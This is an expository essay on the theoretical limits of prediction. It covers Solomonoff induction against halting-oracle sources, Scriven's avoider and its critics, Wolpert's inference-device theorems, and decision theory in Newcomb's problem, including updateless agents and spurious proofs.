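Legg also shows that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical analysis of predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity. A proof that a particular predictor can learn everything of complexity up to n bits would also show that it has no program much shorter than n bits. Any fixed set of consistent axioms can prove such lower bounds only up to some limit. Powerful predictors exist above that limit, but we could not prove from those axioms that any particular one is powerful.

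The contrary-sequence argument also applies to limits on running time and memory, because flipping a digit takes almost none of either. Even a reasoner with a huge finite budget is therefore vulnerable to a rival with a slightly larger one.

### Defeating Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor can learn all the contrary sequences discussed so far, because each can be generated by a program. The program for 010101… is short, and every computable forecaster's contrary sequence has a program too. The predictor meets Putnam's first condition but not his second, since no program computes its forecasts, so his proof does not rule it out. A hostile source would therefore need more than an ordinary computer to generate a contrary sequence for this predictor.

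Sterkenburg proves that no program can even approach the predictor's forecasts from below, through estimates that never decrease. Suppose the source had such a program. It could print 1s until an estimate showed that the forecast for another 1 had passed one half, then print a single 0 and start again. It would never wait forever, because the predictor learns that a run of 1s will continue. The source would then be computable, so the predictor would have to learn its output. But the predictor would also make a bad forecast at each of infinitely many 0s, which is a contradiction.

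A halting oracle is enough, however. A program can approach the Solomonoff probability of any string from below, so it can be written to halt if its estimate ever exceeds a given value q. The source can use the oracle to determine whether that program halts. By checking different values of q, it can find the probability to any desired precision. It does this for the string so far and for the same string followed by a 0 and by a 1, then divides the probability of each longer string by that of the string so far to get the two forecasts.

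Suppose the source calculates the predictor's probability for each possible next digit to within 0.005, then prints the digit with the lower estimate. The two actual probabilities add up to at most 1, so the predictor gave the printed digit a probability of no more than 0.51. It therefore loses at least 0.97 bits on every digit, however long it watches, and more than 970,000 bits on the first million.

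Ord and Kieu (2003) point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that a diagonal argument leads to a contradiction only if a machine can compute its own diagonal function. The source being predicted computes the predictor's diagonal function rather than its own, so it involves no contradiction.

A mixture of all forecasters computable with a halting oracle would learn this source, but a source with a higher-level oracle could defeat the mixture. Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal proofs can be repeated at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

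### A box that solves the halting problem

Now suppose explorers find a box that is a working halting oracle. Its answers do not depend on what anyone predicts. The assumption fails, because the environment contains a hypercomputer, but nothing is trying to mislead the reasoner.

Wei Dai has objected that a reasoner with a prior over computable worlds could never come to believe that the box is genuine. The true hypothesis has a prior of zero, so its probability would stay at zero even if the box solved one famous mathematical problem after another. Dai argues that a human observer would soon be convinced.

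Defenders of the computable prior reply that no finite test could establish what the human claims to know. If the box displays "never halts", we may catch a mistake by running the program. But if it displays "halts" for a program that runs forever, we would have to wait forever to find out. Asking whether the program halts within a million steps, or a billion, would not expose the error, because the box could correctly display "no" each time.

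Suppose an observer applies computable tests, one after another, to a box that claims to be a hypercomputer, and adjusts a degree of belief after each. No such procedure leads to certainty whenever the box is genuine and to disbelief whenever it is not. If the box instead claims to compute an ordinary function, such as multiplication, the observer can achieve both by checking one answer after another and rejecting the box at the first mistake.

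Dai's side can answer that nobody checks every multiplication either. If a box passed every test that clever people could devise for centuries, insisting that it must fail somewhere would look stubborn. That seems right as a description of how scientists behave. But we could check any single multiplication in a finite time, while we could never check some of the halting box's answers.

### A bound for every sequence

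The disagreement about belief leaves open the practical question of whether the reasoner forecasts any worse because it cannot believe in the box. The error bound in the previous section doesn't settle this because it assumes that the true source is in the hypothesis class, but part of its proof holds without assuming any true source.

Let q be any computable predictor, and let K be the length of its shortest program. The Solomonoff mixture ξ includes q with a weight of 2^(−K), so q can take the place of the true source in the first two steps of that proof. For any sequence x, they give

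loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of q on x + K

On every individual sequence, and not just on average, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most K bits more than a computable predictor whose program is K bits long, up to a constant set by the choice of universal machine. The derivation does not depend on where the sequence came from, so the bound holds whether the source is computable, a halting oracle or an adversary.

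Sterkenburg compares this guarantee with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that no one can prove that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. The bound establishes a version of this claim for total loss. A stronger version, in which the mixture's forecasts converge to the correct digits whenever some predictor's do, is false. Because the bound covers only total loss, the mixture may also do badly on particular digits, such as copied bits in an otherwise uncomputable sequence.

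The bound resolves much of Dai's worry about the box. Suppose an observer sees 10,000 of the box's answers, each followed by the result of an independent check. A human might give each answer a probability of 1/2 and then be 99% confident that the check will agree with it. If every check does agree, this rule loses 10,000 bits on the answers and about 145 on the checks. If the rule can be written as a 500-bit program, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most about 10,645 bits in total, compared with 20,000 for a predictor that assigns 1/2 to every answer and every check. Solomonoff's predictor can benefit from the box without a hypothesis that the box is a hypercomputer, because its mixture already includes the human's rule.

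Solomonoff's predictor also loses little when predicting the box's answers. Suppose the box works through a numbered list of all programs and displays whether each one halts. To reproduce the first 2^20 answers, about a million, an ordinary program needs only the number of those programs that halt. It runs them all side by side until that many have stopped, then labels the rest "never halts". The count plays the same role as Legg's number h. It takes about 21 bits, so the predictor loses at most about 21 bits, plus a constant, over all these answers. Doubling the number of answers adds roughly one more bit.

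Other hypercomputers are much harder to predict. A box might display the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. No program can compress these digits by more than a constant number of bits, so the predictor loses about one bit per digit, the same as if it gave 0 and 1 equal probability each time.

Dai is right that the predictor gives no probability to the claim that the box is right about every program, but the predictor loses very little by this when we measure loss in bits. At every stage of the list of halting answers, its weight lies on ordinary programs that contain a count for some finite part of the list. Each of these programs fails somewhere beyond that part, and others with larger counts take over, so the predictor forecasts the next answer well almost every time.

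The loss can be larger when measured in money. Dai describes a game of betting on a sequence of digits, based on the busy beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. The digits are all 1s, except for 0s at positions given by an increasingly sparse series of these numbers. The odds make it worth betting on 0 whenever the probability of a 0 is above roughly 2^(−100). After each 0, a reasoner with the Solomonoff prior also bets on 0 at later positions that have a short description, such as twice the position of the last 0. These bets fail because the next 0 is much further away and, after the first few, its position has no short description. A human who has recognised the pattern avoids them. There are infinitely many 0s, so the reasoner's wasted bets have no limit.

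One objection is that the human has an unfair advantage, since the reasoner was not told that busy beaver numbers were involved. Dai replies that the usual argument for the universal prior is that a reasoner using it will match any computable agent in a computable world, even one with inside knowledge. His example shows that this argument does not extend to payoffs in an uncomputable world. The example is consistent with the bound, which limits the total loss in bits but not how much money depends on each digit.

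The bound still holds against the hostile source, but it guarantees only that Solomonoff's predictor does not do much worse than predictors that fail almost as badly. Solomonoff's predictor loses at least 970,000 bits on the first million digits. The bound limits its excess loss over any computable predictor of length 1,000 to about 1,000 bits, so every such predictor must lose at least about 969,000 bits. A very short program suffices to forecast 1/2 every time, so the source cannot push the loss of Solomonoff's predictor more than a small constant above that program's loss. A forecaster with its own halting oracle could repeat the source's calculation and predict every digit correctly, but the bound covers only comparisons with computable predictors.

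## Whether two equally powerful predictors can share a world

If logic ruled out two equally powerful predictors in one world, the strongest predictor in any world would automatically satisfy the assumption that no comparable hypercomputer exists in its environment. Philosophers debated a version of this question in the 1960s, asking whether anyone could in principle predict everything a person does. Their debate, and a theorem that David Wolpert published four decades later, show that two predictors cannot each be infallible about the other if we can set their questions independently, though they may still be equally powerful.

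### Scriven's avoider

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a person who must choose between options and wants above all to prove a particular predictor wrong. Scriven's critics later called this person the avoider. To make the motive exact, Scriven adds a bonus to the value of any option the predictor fails to foresee. The chooser is an avoider if the bonus is larger than the gap in value between the best option and the worst. For example, if the best option is worth 10 and the worst 4, a bonus of 7 makes the worst option worth 11 when the predictor fails to foresee it, which is more than the 10 the best option is worth when foreseen.

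Scriven also supposes that the avoider knows all the data the predictor uses, and can work out everything these data imply about the choice before making it. Suppose the data correctly imply that the avoider will take option A. The avoider works out this forecast from the same data and takes option B. The forecast is then false, which contradicts the supposition. Scriven concludes that the data imply either a false forecast or none at all.

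The avoider can defeat the predictor even if the predictor announces nothing. Social scientists already knew that a published forecast can defeat itself, for instance when a poll shows a candidate winning and some supporters then vote the other way. Keeping the forecast secret can prevent this, but it doesn't stop an avoider who can repeat the calculation. Scriven argues that in this case the predictor never has a true forecast, even in secret.

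A bystander who knew the predictor's forecast could expect the avoider to do something else and, if there were only two options, could infer which one the avoider would choose. Scriven replies that the avoider may want to defeat the bystander too, and may know what the bystander knows. But with n options, the avoider can defeat at most n − 1 predictors who all name different ones, so an avoider with two options may have to choose which of two opponents to defeat.

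The avoider could also be a computer, since the motive is easy to program. Scriven thought that we could still explain the avoider's choice exactly after it happened, even though nobody could have predicted it, so he did not take his argument to refute determinism. He compared his result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that each system of a certain kind, however much we strengthen it, leaves some formula unproved, though not the same formula in every system. Similarly, he said, each increase in our knowledge of a person makes new predictions possible but leaves others impossible.

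### The Compatibility Premise

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson argue that Scriven's proof depends on a hidden premise. They first defend him against a common objection, that the predictor should make a forecast and then reverse it. The objection fails because the avoider repeats the whole calculation, including every reversal, and acts against the final result.

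Their own objection concerns how much calculation each side can do. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had everything the task required, since otherwise it shows only that this particular predictor was not good enough. The avoider must also be able to calculate enough to work out the forecast, or the forecast may come true. We can assume that both sides have perfect knowledge and reliability, but we can't simply assume that both can calculate enough, because the amount each side needs depends on how much the other does.

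Suppose each side predicts the other by simulating it step by step, which takes 10 more steps than the other side uses. A side that runs out of steps stops and falls back on a default.

| Predictor's budget | Avoider's budget | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 900 steps | The avoider uses all 900 without finishing. The predictor finishes in 910 and correctly forecasts the avoider's default choice. |
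| 1,000 steps | 1,100 steps | The predictor uses all 1,000 without finishing and makes a default guess. The avoider finishes in 1,010 and does the opposite. |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | Each side would need 1,010. Neither finishes, and one guess meets another. |

No choice of budgets lets both the predictor and the avoider finish, because each would have to use 10 steps more than the other.

Scriven's argument needs a pair of calculation budgets that lets both the predictor and the avoider finish. Lewis and Richardson call the claim that such a pair exists the Compatibility Premise, and illustrate it with two diagrams. Each diagram plots the predictor's budget on one axis and the avoider's on the other. In the diagram where the premise is true, the region in which the predictor finishes overlaps the region in which the avoider finishes, towards the upper right, where both budgets are large.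 In the diagram where it is false, the two regions never overlap, so at least one side always fails to finish. The step counts above give a diagram of the second kind, and neither side finishes in the diagonal strip between the two regions.

The premise would still fail if the predictor used a cleverer method than step-by-step simulation. For the predictor, finishing means validly working out what the avoider will do. If the avoider also finishes, the forecast turns out false, so it was not valid. Lewis and Richardson therefore read Scriven's proof as a refutation of his own premise. In a note, they compare the predictor and the avoider to countries in an arms race. If each country feels safe only when it has more weapons than the other, they cannot both feel safe.

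Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation to finish" is ambiguous. It may mean that for any avoider there could be a predictor that can do enough calculation, and that for any predictor there could be an avoider that can. Both of these claims are true. It may also mean that a single predictor and a single avoider could each do enough against the other, which is the Compatibility Premise. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every possible predictor there is some avoider it cannot predict, but they deny that any one avoider defeats every possible predictor. Scriven needs such an avoider if the unpredictability is to belong to the avoider's behaviour.

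The contrary sources in Putnam's argument and its successors fit the weaker claim, since each defeats a particular forecaster, though a more powerful one can predict it. Scriven's comparison with Gödel also supports only the weaker claim, since Gödel's theorem gives each system its own unprovable formula.

Scriven could try to avoid the Compatibility Premise by giving the avoider no limit. This avoider postpones its choice until it has either repeated the forecast or found that the predictor cannot finish. Lewis and Richardson agree that such an avoider would defeat every predictor, since no finite amount of calculation would be enough to predict it, but they deny that it is possible. If an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and when the two meet neither will stop before finishing. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the premise would be true. So if the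 premise is false, both must calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson grant that an avoider may have any limit, however high, but not that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Theories of ideal prediction in effect grant this when they give a reasoner a halting oracle, so the reply does not apply to them unchanged. But the oracle does not help against a rival that uses the same one. Two reasoners with oracles of the same level are like the two sides with 1,000 steps each, and a higher-level oracle works like a larger budget. Assuming that the environment contains no comparable hypercomputer settles such contests by giving the reasoner the advantage.

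### When the avoider learns the forecast

An agent trying to avoid being predicted doesn't have to calculate anything if it is told the forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, gives the example of a box that flashes red when fed the prediction that it will flash green, and green when fed the prediction that it will flash red. Anyone could build this counterpredictive device on a tabletop, and it would work in a deterministic world.

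Suppose a predictor must write down a forecast P of the box's action A, and the box reads P before acting. The box then does the opposite of P, so A never equals P and the forecast is always wrong, however much computing power or knowledge the predictor has.

An observer outside the universe has no such difficulty. Suppose the predictor cannot settle on a forecast and writes "red" by default, and the box flashes green. The outside observer, who knows the laws and the initial state, can work out both events and forecast green. The laws determine P and A, and the observer's forecast is a third quantity that can take whatever value A has. The embedded predictor's forecast is P itself, an event inside the universe, and nothing guarantees that the laws will make P and A the same.

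In a deterministic world, complete data imply what the avoider will do, and an external observer could derive it. Scriven was therefore mistaken to conclude that the data imply a false forecast or none. The embedded predictor fails because deriving the answer is one of the causes of what happens.

Embedded predictors can sometimes succeed. If we rewired the box to flash whichever colour it read, every forecast would come true. An astronomer's calculations have no noticeable effect on Jupiter's orbit, so the astronomer can predict it as if from outside the system. Problems arise when a forecast changes the event in a way that makes the forecast false. Ismael calls such effects interference. They hardly matter for predicting tides, but they matter a great deal for elections and stock markets, where people act on each other's forecasts.

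Ismael mainly asks how the box can be possible if determinism is true. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore predict the whole future. If such an intelligence could be part of a deterministic universe, it should be able to predict what the box will do, yet the box should be able to defeat that prediction.

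She answers that determinism does not give any part of the universe the information it would need to predict later events. In Newton's physics, a predictor could list every past event it had discovered and still be wrong, because a body missing from the list could change the outcome. It would also have to know that the list was complete, which no amount of local observation could establish. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so an event tomorrow can depend on distant events whose signals have not reached the predictor today. A predictor inside the universe therefore never has enough data to determine a later event before it happens.

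This explains why Laplace's intelligence could not be part of the universe, but it does little to explain the tabletop box. Even if we shielded the box from distant influences and gave the predictor complete plans of it, a revealed forecast would still be wrong. Ismael's own analysis shows that interference is enough to explain this case. To simulate the box, the predictor needs to know the box's input, and that input is the result of the simulation.

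Critics reply that physics has nothing to explain here, because the description contradicts itself. Nobody can correctly predict that you will take the train if hearing the prediction will make you drive, whether or not the world is deterministic. The critics are right about the contradiction, but we can't tell from logic alone which part of the description will fail in a given world. Ismael tries to answer that question with an account of what an embedded predictor can know.

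The box has almost no computing power, so limiting what each object can compute is not enough. A theorist also has to keep the forecast from leaking, as with the machine that receives an ideal predictor's forecast by wire. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills boxes according to its forecast of a player's choice, and the player cannot look inside before choosing. But a player with enough computing power might still calculate the forecast, as Scriven's avoider does.

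### Wolpert's inference devices

Scriven's argument involves a motive and a limit on calculation. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a related result without either. It starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe, where each history u covers all of time. Anything we might want to know, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon, is a function of u.

An inference device is a pair of such functions. The set-up function X gives the device's configuration, including any question we put to it. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. The device infers a quantity Γ (the Greek letter gamma) if, for every possible value γ of Γ, it has some set-up x with this property:

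in every history where X = x, Y = 1 if Γ = γ, and Y = −1 otherwise

For example, to infer whether the sky will be cloudy or clear at noon, a device needs one set-up that always correctly answers "Will it be cloudy?" and another that always correctly answers "Will it be clear?"

The definition does not specify the order of events, so it covers observing the present and remembering the past as well as predicting the future. It also does not specify how the device works, so it covers devices that contain oracles. The standard is very lenient, because a device gets credit for a guaranteed right answer even if the answer is right by accident. This strengthens Wolpert's impossibility results, since devices fail to meet even this easy standard, but it weakens his positive results, since a device may meet it without doing anything we would normally call predicting.

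Every device fails to infer at least one quantity, its own answer. If we ask a device whether its answer to this question will be no, both "yes" and "no" are wrong. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) turns this into a question about the physical future. We take every state of the universe in which the device is answering yes at eleven o'clock, and use the laws of physics to determine the set of states these become at noon. Before eleven, we ask the device whether the universe at noon will be outside that set. If it answers yes, the universe will be inside, and if it answers no, outside.

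Laplace could not escape this limit by building a second device to answer the questions the first cannot answer correctly, and an overseer to choose between them. The combined system would count as a single device, so there would still be some question it could not answer correctly.

Although a device can't infer its own answer, another device may be able to. Wolpert proves that two devices, Alice and Bob, cannot both infer each other's answers if their set-ups are independent, meaning that each of Alice's set-ups occurs together with each of Bob's in some possible history.

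- If Alice infers Bob's answer, she has a set-up for the question "Is Bob's answer yes?" that guarantees A = B.
- If Bob infers Alice's answer, he has a set-up for the question "Is Alice's answer no?" that guarantees B = −A.
- Some history contains both set-ups, because they are independent. In that history A = B = −A, which is impossible when A is 1 or −1.

We can also picture the proof as a grid, with a row for each of Alice's set-ups and a column for each of Bob's. Each square contains "agree" or "differ", depending on whether their answers match. If Alice is infallible about Bob, some row must contain only "agree", and if Bob is infallible about Alice, some column must contain only "differ". Every row crosses every column, so the square where these two meet would have to contain both words, which is impossible. Alice and Bob therefore cannot both be infallible about each other.

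In this proof, Alice corresponds to Scriven's predictor and Bob to the avoider. The avoider wants to defeat the predictor, whereas Bob contradicts Alice only because he is trying to answer a question about her correctly.

The proof does not depend on computing power. Alice and Bob may be equally powerful or very unequal, and either may contain an oracle of any level. The theorem allows Alice to be infallible about Bob, as long as Bob is sometimes wrong about Alice. It also allows both to be right about a restricted set of questions. For example, if we only ask each whether the other's answer is yes, both can always answer yes and be correct.

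The independence condition is also essential. Suppose a single switch sets up both devices. In one position their answers always agree, and in the other they always differ. Alice can use the first position to find out whether Bob's answer is yes and the second to find out whether it is no. Bob can do the same for Alice, so they infer each other. Even when each pair of devices has independent set-ups, three devices can infer one another in a circle, with the first inferring the second, the second inferring the third, and the third inferring the first. They cannot do so if every combination of the three set-ups is possible.

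### At most one universal device

Alice may be able to infer Bob's answer but not be able to find out how he would respond to an input she chooses. Wolpert calls the second ability strong inference and compares it to a universal Turing machine's ability to run any other machine on any input. Alice strongly infers Bob if, for each of Bob's set-ups and each of the two questions about his answer, she has a set-up that forces Bob into that set-up and guarantees that she answers the question correctly.

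No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their set-ups are not independent. Suppose Alice and Bob could, and let a be any set-up for Alice. Because Bob strongly infers Alice, he has a set-up b that forces Alice into a and guarantees that B = −A. Because Alice strongly infers Bob, she has a set-up c that forces Bob into b and guarantees that A = B. In any history where Alice has set-up c, Bob has set-up b, so B equals both A and −A, which is impossible.

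Strong inference is also transitive. If Alice strongly infers Bob and Bob strongly infers Carol, then Alice strongly infers Carol. A chain of strong inferences can never return to its start, so the devices in a world form a ranking, much as oracles do.

Wolpert defines a universal device as one that strongly infers every other device in its world and infers every other quantity under consideration. A world can contain at most one. This theorem is about universal devices, although his abstract says that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device". A world may contain many devices ranked so that each strongly infers those below it.

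Wolpert calls his results on mutual inference, partly in jest, a "monotheism theorem". Scriven made the same joke in 1965, remarking that only monotheism is compatible with omniscience. Wolpert adds that the same physical machine an hour later counts as a separate device, a copy of the earlier one. A physical machine could therefore be universal at no more than one moment. It would also need infinitely many possible set-ups.

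A reasoner that can emulate everything else in its world, and also force everything else into any set-up, logically cannot have an equal. But this requires control as well as computing power. A reasoner that only has to forecast what it observes does not need that control, so the monotheism theorem does not show that such a reasoner cannot have an equal.

### Mutual prediction with errors

The impossibility of mutual inference depends on requiring correct answers in every possible history. Wolpert also considers devices that are sometimes wrong. He assigns probabilities to the histories and scores a device on each question by its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, using the best available set-up. He then averages these scores over the questions. A perfect device scores 1, and one that answers by tossing a coin scores 0.

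With this measure, two devices with independent set-ups, as defined above, can both have an accuracy as close to 1 as we like. The following probabilities are one case of Wolpert's example.

| Question to Alice | Question to Bob | Probability | Their answers | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Bob's answer yes? | Is Alice's answer yes? | 99.4% | agree | both |
| Is Bob's answer yes? | Is Alice's answer no? | 0.2% | differ | Bob |
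| Is Bob's answer no? | Is Alice's answer yes? | 0.2% | differ | Alice |
| Is Bob's answer no? | Is Alice's answer no? | 0.2% | differ | both |

Alice is right about 99.8% of the time when asked whether Bob's answer is yes, and always right when asked whether it is no. Her accuracy and Bob's are both 0.998. Neither is infallible, because every combination of questions is still possible. But the two combinations that force one of them to be wrong occur only 0.4% of the time, and we could make them even rarer.

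The devices in this example are highly accurate because the awkward combinations are rare, which a stricter kind of independence prevents. Suppose two separate coin tosses choose the questions, so that each row of the table has a probability of 25%. In the two middle rows, exactly one device is right, whatever their answers are. In the other two rows, both may be right. Alice's and Bob's chances of being right therefore add up to at most 150%, which means that their accuracies add up to at most 1. The product of their accuracies is then at most 1/4, which is the bound Wolpert proves.

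The devices reach the bound when each has an accuracy of 1/2, for instance when each is always right on one question and no better than chance on the other. If one is perfect, the other has an accuracy of 0. Wolpert notes that this resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also limits a product of two uncertainties, although his result involves no quantum mechanics.

All these devices have to answer yes or no. A predictor that can announce a probability instead may be able to predict an equal correctly. Scriven thought an avoider could falsify such forecasts just as easily. If the predictor expects the avoider to choose from a certain group of options r% of the time, the avoider can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time. But if the forecast is 50%, this method makes the forecast true.

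The avoider could respond to a 50% forecast with some other frequency, but only if that frequency jumps suddenly as the forecast changes. Suppose someone takes an option with frequency f(p), which varies continuously with the announced probability p. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so f(p) = p for at least one value of p, and a predictor who announces that value will be right. For example, if a candidate's share of the vote is 60% minus one fifth of the share announced in a poll, the pollster can safely announce 50%. Scriven discusses a theorem by the economist Herbert Simon which shows that correct public forecasts of this kind are possible in some circumstances.

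Scriven answers that real responses may jump. Suppose a candidate will receive 52% of the vote, but supporters who make up 5% of the electorate will desert if a poll shows the candidate above 50%. An announcement above 50% produces a vote of 47%, and any other announcement produces 52%, so no announcement is correct. The machine that always prints the less likely digit has the same kind of jump, because its chance of printing a 1 falls from 1 to 0 when the forecast probability of a 1 reaches one half.

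A correct forecast becomes possible again if the response at the jump can take an intermediate value. For example, if the poll shows exactly 50% and 2% of the electorate then deserts the candidate, the candidate receives 50%. Similarly, the machine could toss a fair coin when the forecast is exactly one half, instead of always printing 0. A forecast of one half would then be correct, and the machine would still never print a digit that the predictor considered more likely. Reflective oracles use randomisation in this way to let equally powerful machines predict one another's probabilities consistently.

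## Decision problems whose predictor rivals the decider

Standard theories of choice treat an action as independent of everything except its effects. In the version named after the statistician Leonard Savage, each action a comes with a probability P_a(e) for every possible outcome e, and each outcome has a value u(e). The decider takes the action with the highest expected value:

best action = the a that maximises Σ P_a(e) × u(e)

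In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call this model dualistic because the agent is separate from its environment. The environment receives the agent's actions and has no other information about the agent. The model is accurate for a program playing chess, and AIXI's environments have the same form.

If something in the environment can calculate the agent's choice, however, it can act on that choice in advance. The hidden state s, which covers whatever the agent cannot see when it decides, may then vary with the action. Decision theorists disagree about how to allow for this:

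evidential: P_a(e) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

causal: P_a(e) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the hidden state, but causal decision theory does not, because the action cannot change a state that is already fixed. Their formulas agree whenever P(s | a) = P(s). Everitt and colleagues argue that Savage's model cannot properly represent a problem in which the formulas differ, because it requires a value for P_a but gives no way to choose between P(s | a) and P(s).

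If the environment contains no comparable hypercomputer, nothing in it can calculate the decider's choice exactly, but this difference can still arise in other ways. For example, Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people both ill and fond of cats. Petting a kitten is then evidence of infection, although the parasite calculates nothing. A theorist who uses the assumption to justify Savage's formula therefore also has to rule out common causes and cruder kinds of prediction.

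### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The player may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. On the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. On the causal calculation, the opaque box is full with some probability q that the choice cannot affect. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

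The two theories disagree even with a weak predictor, because the evidential calculation favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that most people who take both boxes leave with $1,000, while almost all who take one leave with $1,000,000. He still considers it rational to take both, because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than taking one.

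This description of the problem omits how the predictor reaches its forecast and what the player can work out about the predictor. Both depend on whether the predictor or the player has more computing power.

### Three orderings of power

Arbital shows how to specify the order with two agents, X and Y, where Y can predict X but X can only prove things about Y. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a post that develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, puts such a pair into Newcomb's problem. X has a halting oracle and the axioms of set theory, and Y has a level-2 oracle and the weaker axioms of arithmetic. Whichever agent is the player looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

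Suppose first that Y is the predictor and X is the player. X's choice depends on which proofs exist in set theory. Whether a search for a given proof ever succeeds is a halting question, so Y can answer it and work out what X will choose. X cannot simulate Y, but it can prove from its axioms that Y's forecast will be right, and therefore that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If its axioms are consistent, it cannot prove that any action yields more, so it takes one box and receives the $1,000,000.

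When the roles are swapped, Y is the player and can determine X's forecast before choosing. Y takes both boxes whatever the forecast, because that choice has the highest payoff it can prove, which is $1,001,000 if X has forecast one box and $1,000 if X has forecast both. X cannot simulate Y, but it can prove that Y will take both boxes in either case, so it leaves the opaque box empty and Y gets $1,000.

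| Predictor | Player | Player's choice | Player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y (higher oracle) | X (stronger axioms) | one box | $1,000,000 |
| X (stronger axioms) | Y (higher oracle) | both boxes | $1,000 |

The same reversal occurs without a level-2 oracle. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, one side searches all proofs in arithmetic, and the other searches proofs in set theory up to a fixed length.

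The assumption holds for Y in both rows, but as a player Y earns $999,000 less than X. Y also earns less than a one-line program that always takes one box, because X would reward that program. So the assumption may guarantee a reasoner good forecasts but not good results.

One could reply that Y is right to take both boxes, because calculating X's forecast amounts to looking inside the opaque box. A commenter on the second post grants that this is arguable, but worries that the player can prove that taking one box would yield nothing and cannot prove it would yield $1,000,000.

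Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe another game in which the better predictor wins less money. A human and a powerful predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the predictor is good but not how it works, and so writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, its best reply, so the human gains from being unable to calculate the predictor's move.

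If the player and the predictor are equally powerful and each tries to simulate the other, neither ever finishes. The predictor runs the player's program, which runs the predictor's program, which runs the player's program again. Giving both a higher oracle doesn't help, because they remain equally powerful. If both have a time limit instead, Lewis and Richardson's Compatibility Premise fails, because they can't both have enough time to finish simulating each other. The result then depends on what each does when its time runs out. If the predictor leaves the opaque box empty by default and the player takes both boxes, the player gets $1,000.

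### What would follow from another choice

A player that avoids simulation still has to compare its options. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes Newcomb's problem as a program U that calls the player's program A twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. In outline:

box = 1,000,000 if A returns "one", otherwise 0

payment = box if A returns "one", otherwise box + 1,000

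A is deterministic, so it returns only one of the two answers. To choose well, it has to know what payoff U would give if A returned the other answer, but A logically cannot return it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an idealised decision theory needs a method for answering such questions, and that neither standard theory has one.

Evidential decision theory needs the probability of each payment given the action. An accurate description of A gives the action A doesn't take a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on that action are undefined. Adding a little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent almost always takes a bad action, and takes the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would expect to need an expensive reset, so the calculation may favour the bad action.

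Causal decision theory changes the output of the second call to A and leaves the first alone. If A actually takes one box, the theory therefore assigns taking both a payment of $1,001,000, which U can never make. The updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 changes the outputs of both calls together, so the possible payments are $1,000,000 and $1,000. But it is hard to specify which parts of the world count as calls to A, because a predictor might use a copy written in another programming language, or an imperfect model that is right 80% of the time.

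Instead of searching for copies of itself, the agent A can search for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns a, then U pays u", and pick the action with the highest payment. For Newcomb's problem, both statements that A needs follow from the text of U. By proving such a statement, A accounts for every copy of itself, however the predictor has disguised it.

This proof-searching method can fail because a false premise implies everything. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low. The actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. To find the best action available to the program, the method tries to prove that some action leads to 3, checking Med before High. The axioms prove that the program does not return Med, so they also prove "if the program returns Med, the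 outcome is 3". This proof is valid but spurious, and it leads the method to pick Med even though High is better.

An agent that acts on a spurious proof about itself can make the proof's premise true. If A came across a proof that it takes both boxes, it would follow that taking one box pays nothing, and A would then take both. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* constructs an agent that fails this way because a malicious program supplies it with a valid but spurious proof.

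Slepnev prevents this with a rule from Vladimir Nesov, known as playing chicken with the universe. A first checks whether its axioms prove that it will not take some action. If they do, it takes that action at once. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so sound axioms, which prove only true statements, cannot yield such a proof. A then finds that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. It finds no other payments, so it takes one box.

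The rule requires an unlimited search, because A has to establish that no such proof of any length exists. A halting oracle can do this. If the search had a length limit, A's choice could depend on that arbitrary number. Without a limit, A takes the action that can be proved best from its axioms, if there is one.

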